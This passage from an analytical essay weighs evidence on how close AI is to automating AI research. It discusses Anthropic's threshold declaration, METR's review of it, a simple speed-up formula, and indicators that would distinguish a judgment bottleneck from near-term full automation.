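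They also argue that how soon AI changes society will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. That is plausible for hospitals or courts, which change slowly, but less persuasive for AI laboratories, where the people building the tools also use them and have strong reasons to change how they work. The chasm is therefore the better argument against early automation of AI research. It is a claim about the path, and the weak results on open-ended work moderately support it, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

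### Anthropic's decision to act on expectations

Anthropic had to decide whether to declare its threshold met while this evidence was incomplete. Its policy requires that the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double, and that the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power. Cotra explains that the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

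METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that this risk was very low for the models of the time, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative. METR asked for more leading indicators and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

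In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models. In July, OpenAI had judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of its new models reached its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

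Companies have a good reason to act on expectations, because a rate of progress takes time to measure. METR's main index estimate used about a year of faster progress, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited until it was sure of a doubling might have had the capability for a year before it responded. This negative lead time would be longest when AI was speeding up the research most.

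But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectation, especially when the best evidence is secret. Unless the company states what it expects and by when, later events can hardly show its declaration to be wrong. It was reasonable for the company to treat precursors as a reason to prepare, but its decision adds little to what METR had already found about how close full automation is.

### Which component would hold research back

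If the sceptics are right, the bottleneck is judgment about open-ended problems, which includes deciding what is worth studying, recognising when a result matters and finding new methods. In July, after code output at Anthropic had risen eightfold, METR (2026) considered the related possibility that code is of limited use without more of the other work in research. If so, researchers will spend their time on that other work instead, and coding itself may have become at least 23 times as fast.

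A simple formula shows how much the remaining work matters. If a share s of research time gains nothing from AI and the rest becomes a times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/a).

If judgment takes 30% of researchers' time and everything else becomes 23 times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 3 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 3.3 times. For Cotra's tenfold figure to be right, at most a tenth of the original work can still take as long as it used to.

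By Cotra's method, a threefold gain in labour would make algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That figure is within METR's range and equals its estimate when it included other developers' models. The published evidence is therefore compatible with judgment already holding researchers back. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

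The two sides should expect different results over the next year or so:

| What to watch | If judgment is the bottleneck | If full automation is close |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on checkable tasks | Keep growing fast | Keep growing fast |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | Levels off or falls back | Rises well above twice the old rate |
| OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Most still need human help | Few need human help |
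| Final scores on TasteVal | Keep doubling about every 14 months | Start to grow faster |
| Evaluations designed by AI | METR's staff still find few useful | METR's staff use many of them |
| Inventing a method the model has not seen | Small part of the human gain | Most of the human gain |

Both sides expect time horizons to keep growing, so further growth has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A slowdown would be much more informative and would count against early automation.

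A steady pace of progress at Anthropic would be harder to interpret than the table suggests. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, the company needs increasing help from AI to keep progressing at twice the old rate. AI's contribution could therefore still be growing even if the pace held steady for another year.

The most informative test would be whether models can invent new methods. Suppose someone who expects full automation by the end of 2028 gives a 60% chance that by mid-2027 a model will achieve at least half the human gain on a new test like Epoch AI's, and a sceptic gives 15%. Success would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 30% estimate of automation by the end of 2028 to 63%. Failure would lower it to 17%. Epoch AI would need to choose several methods that the models had never seen, before knowing how the models would do.
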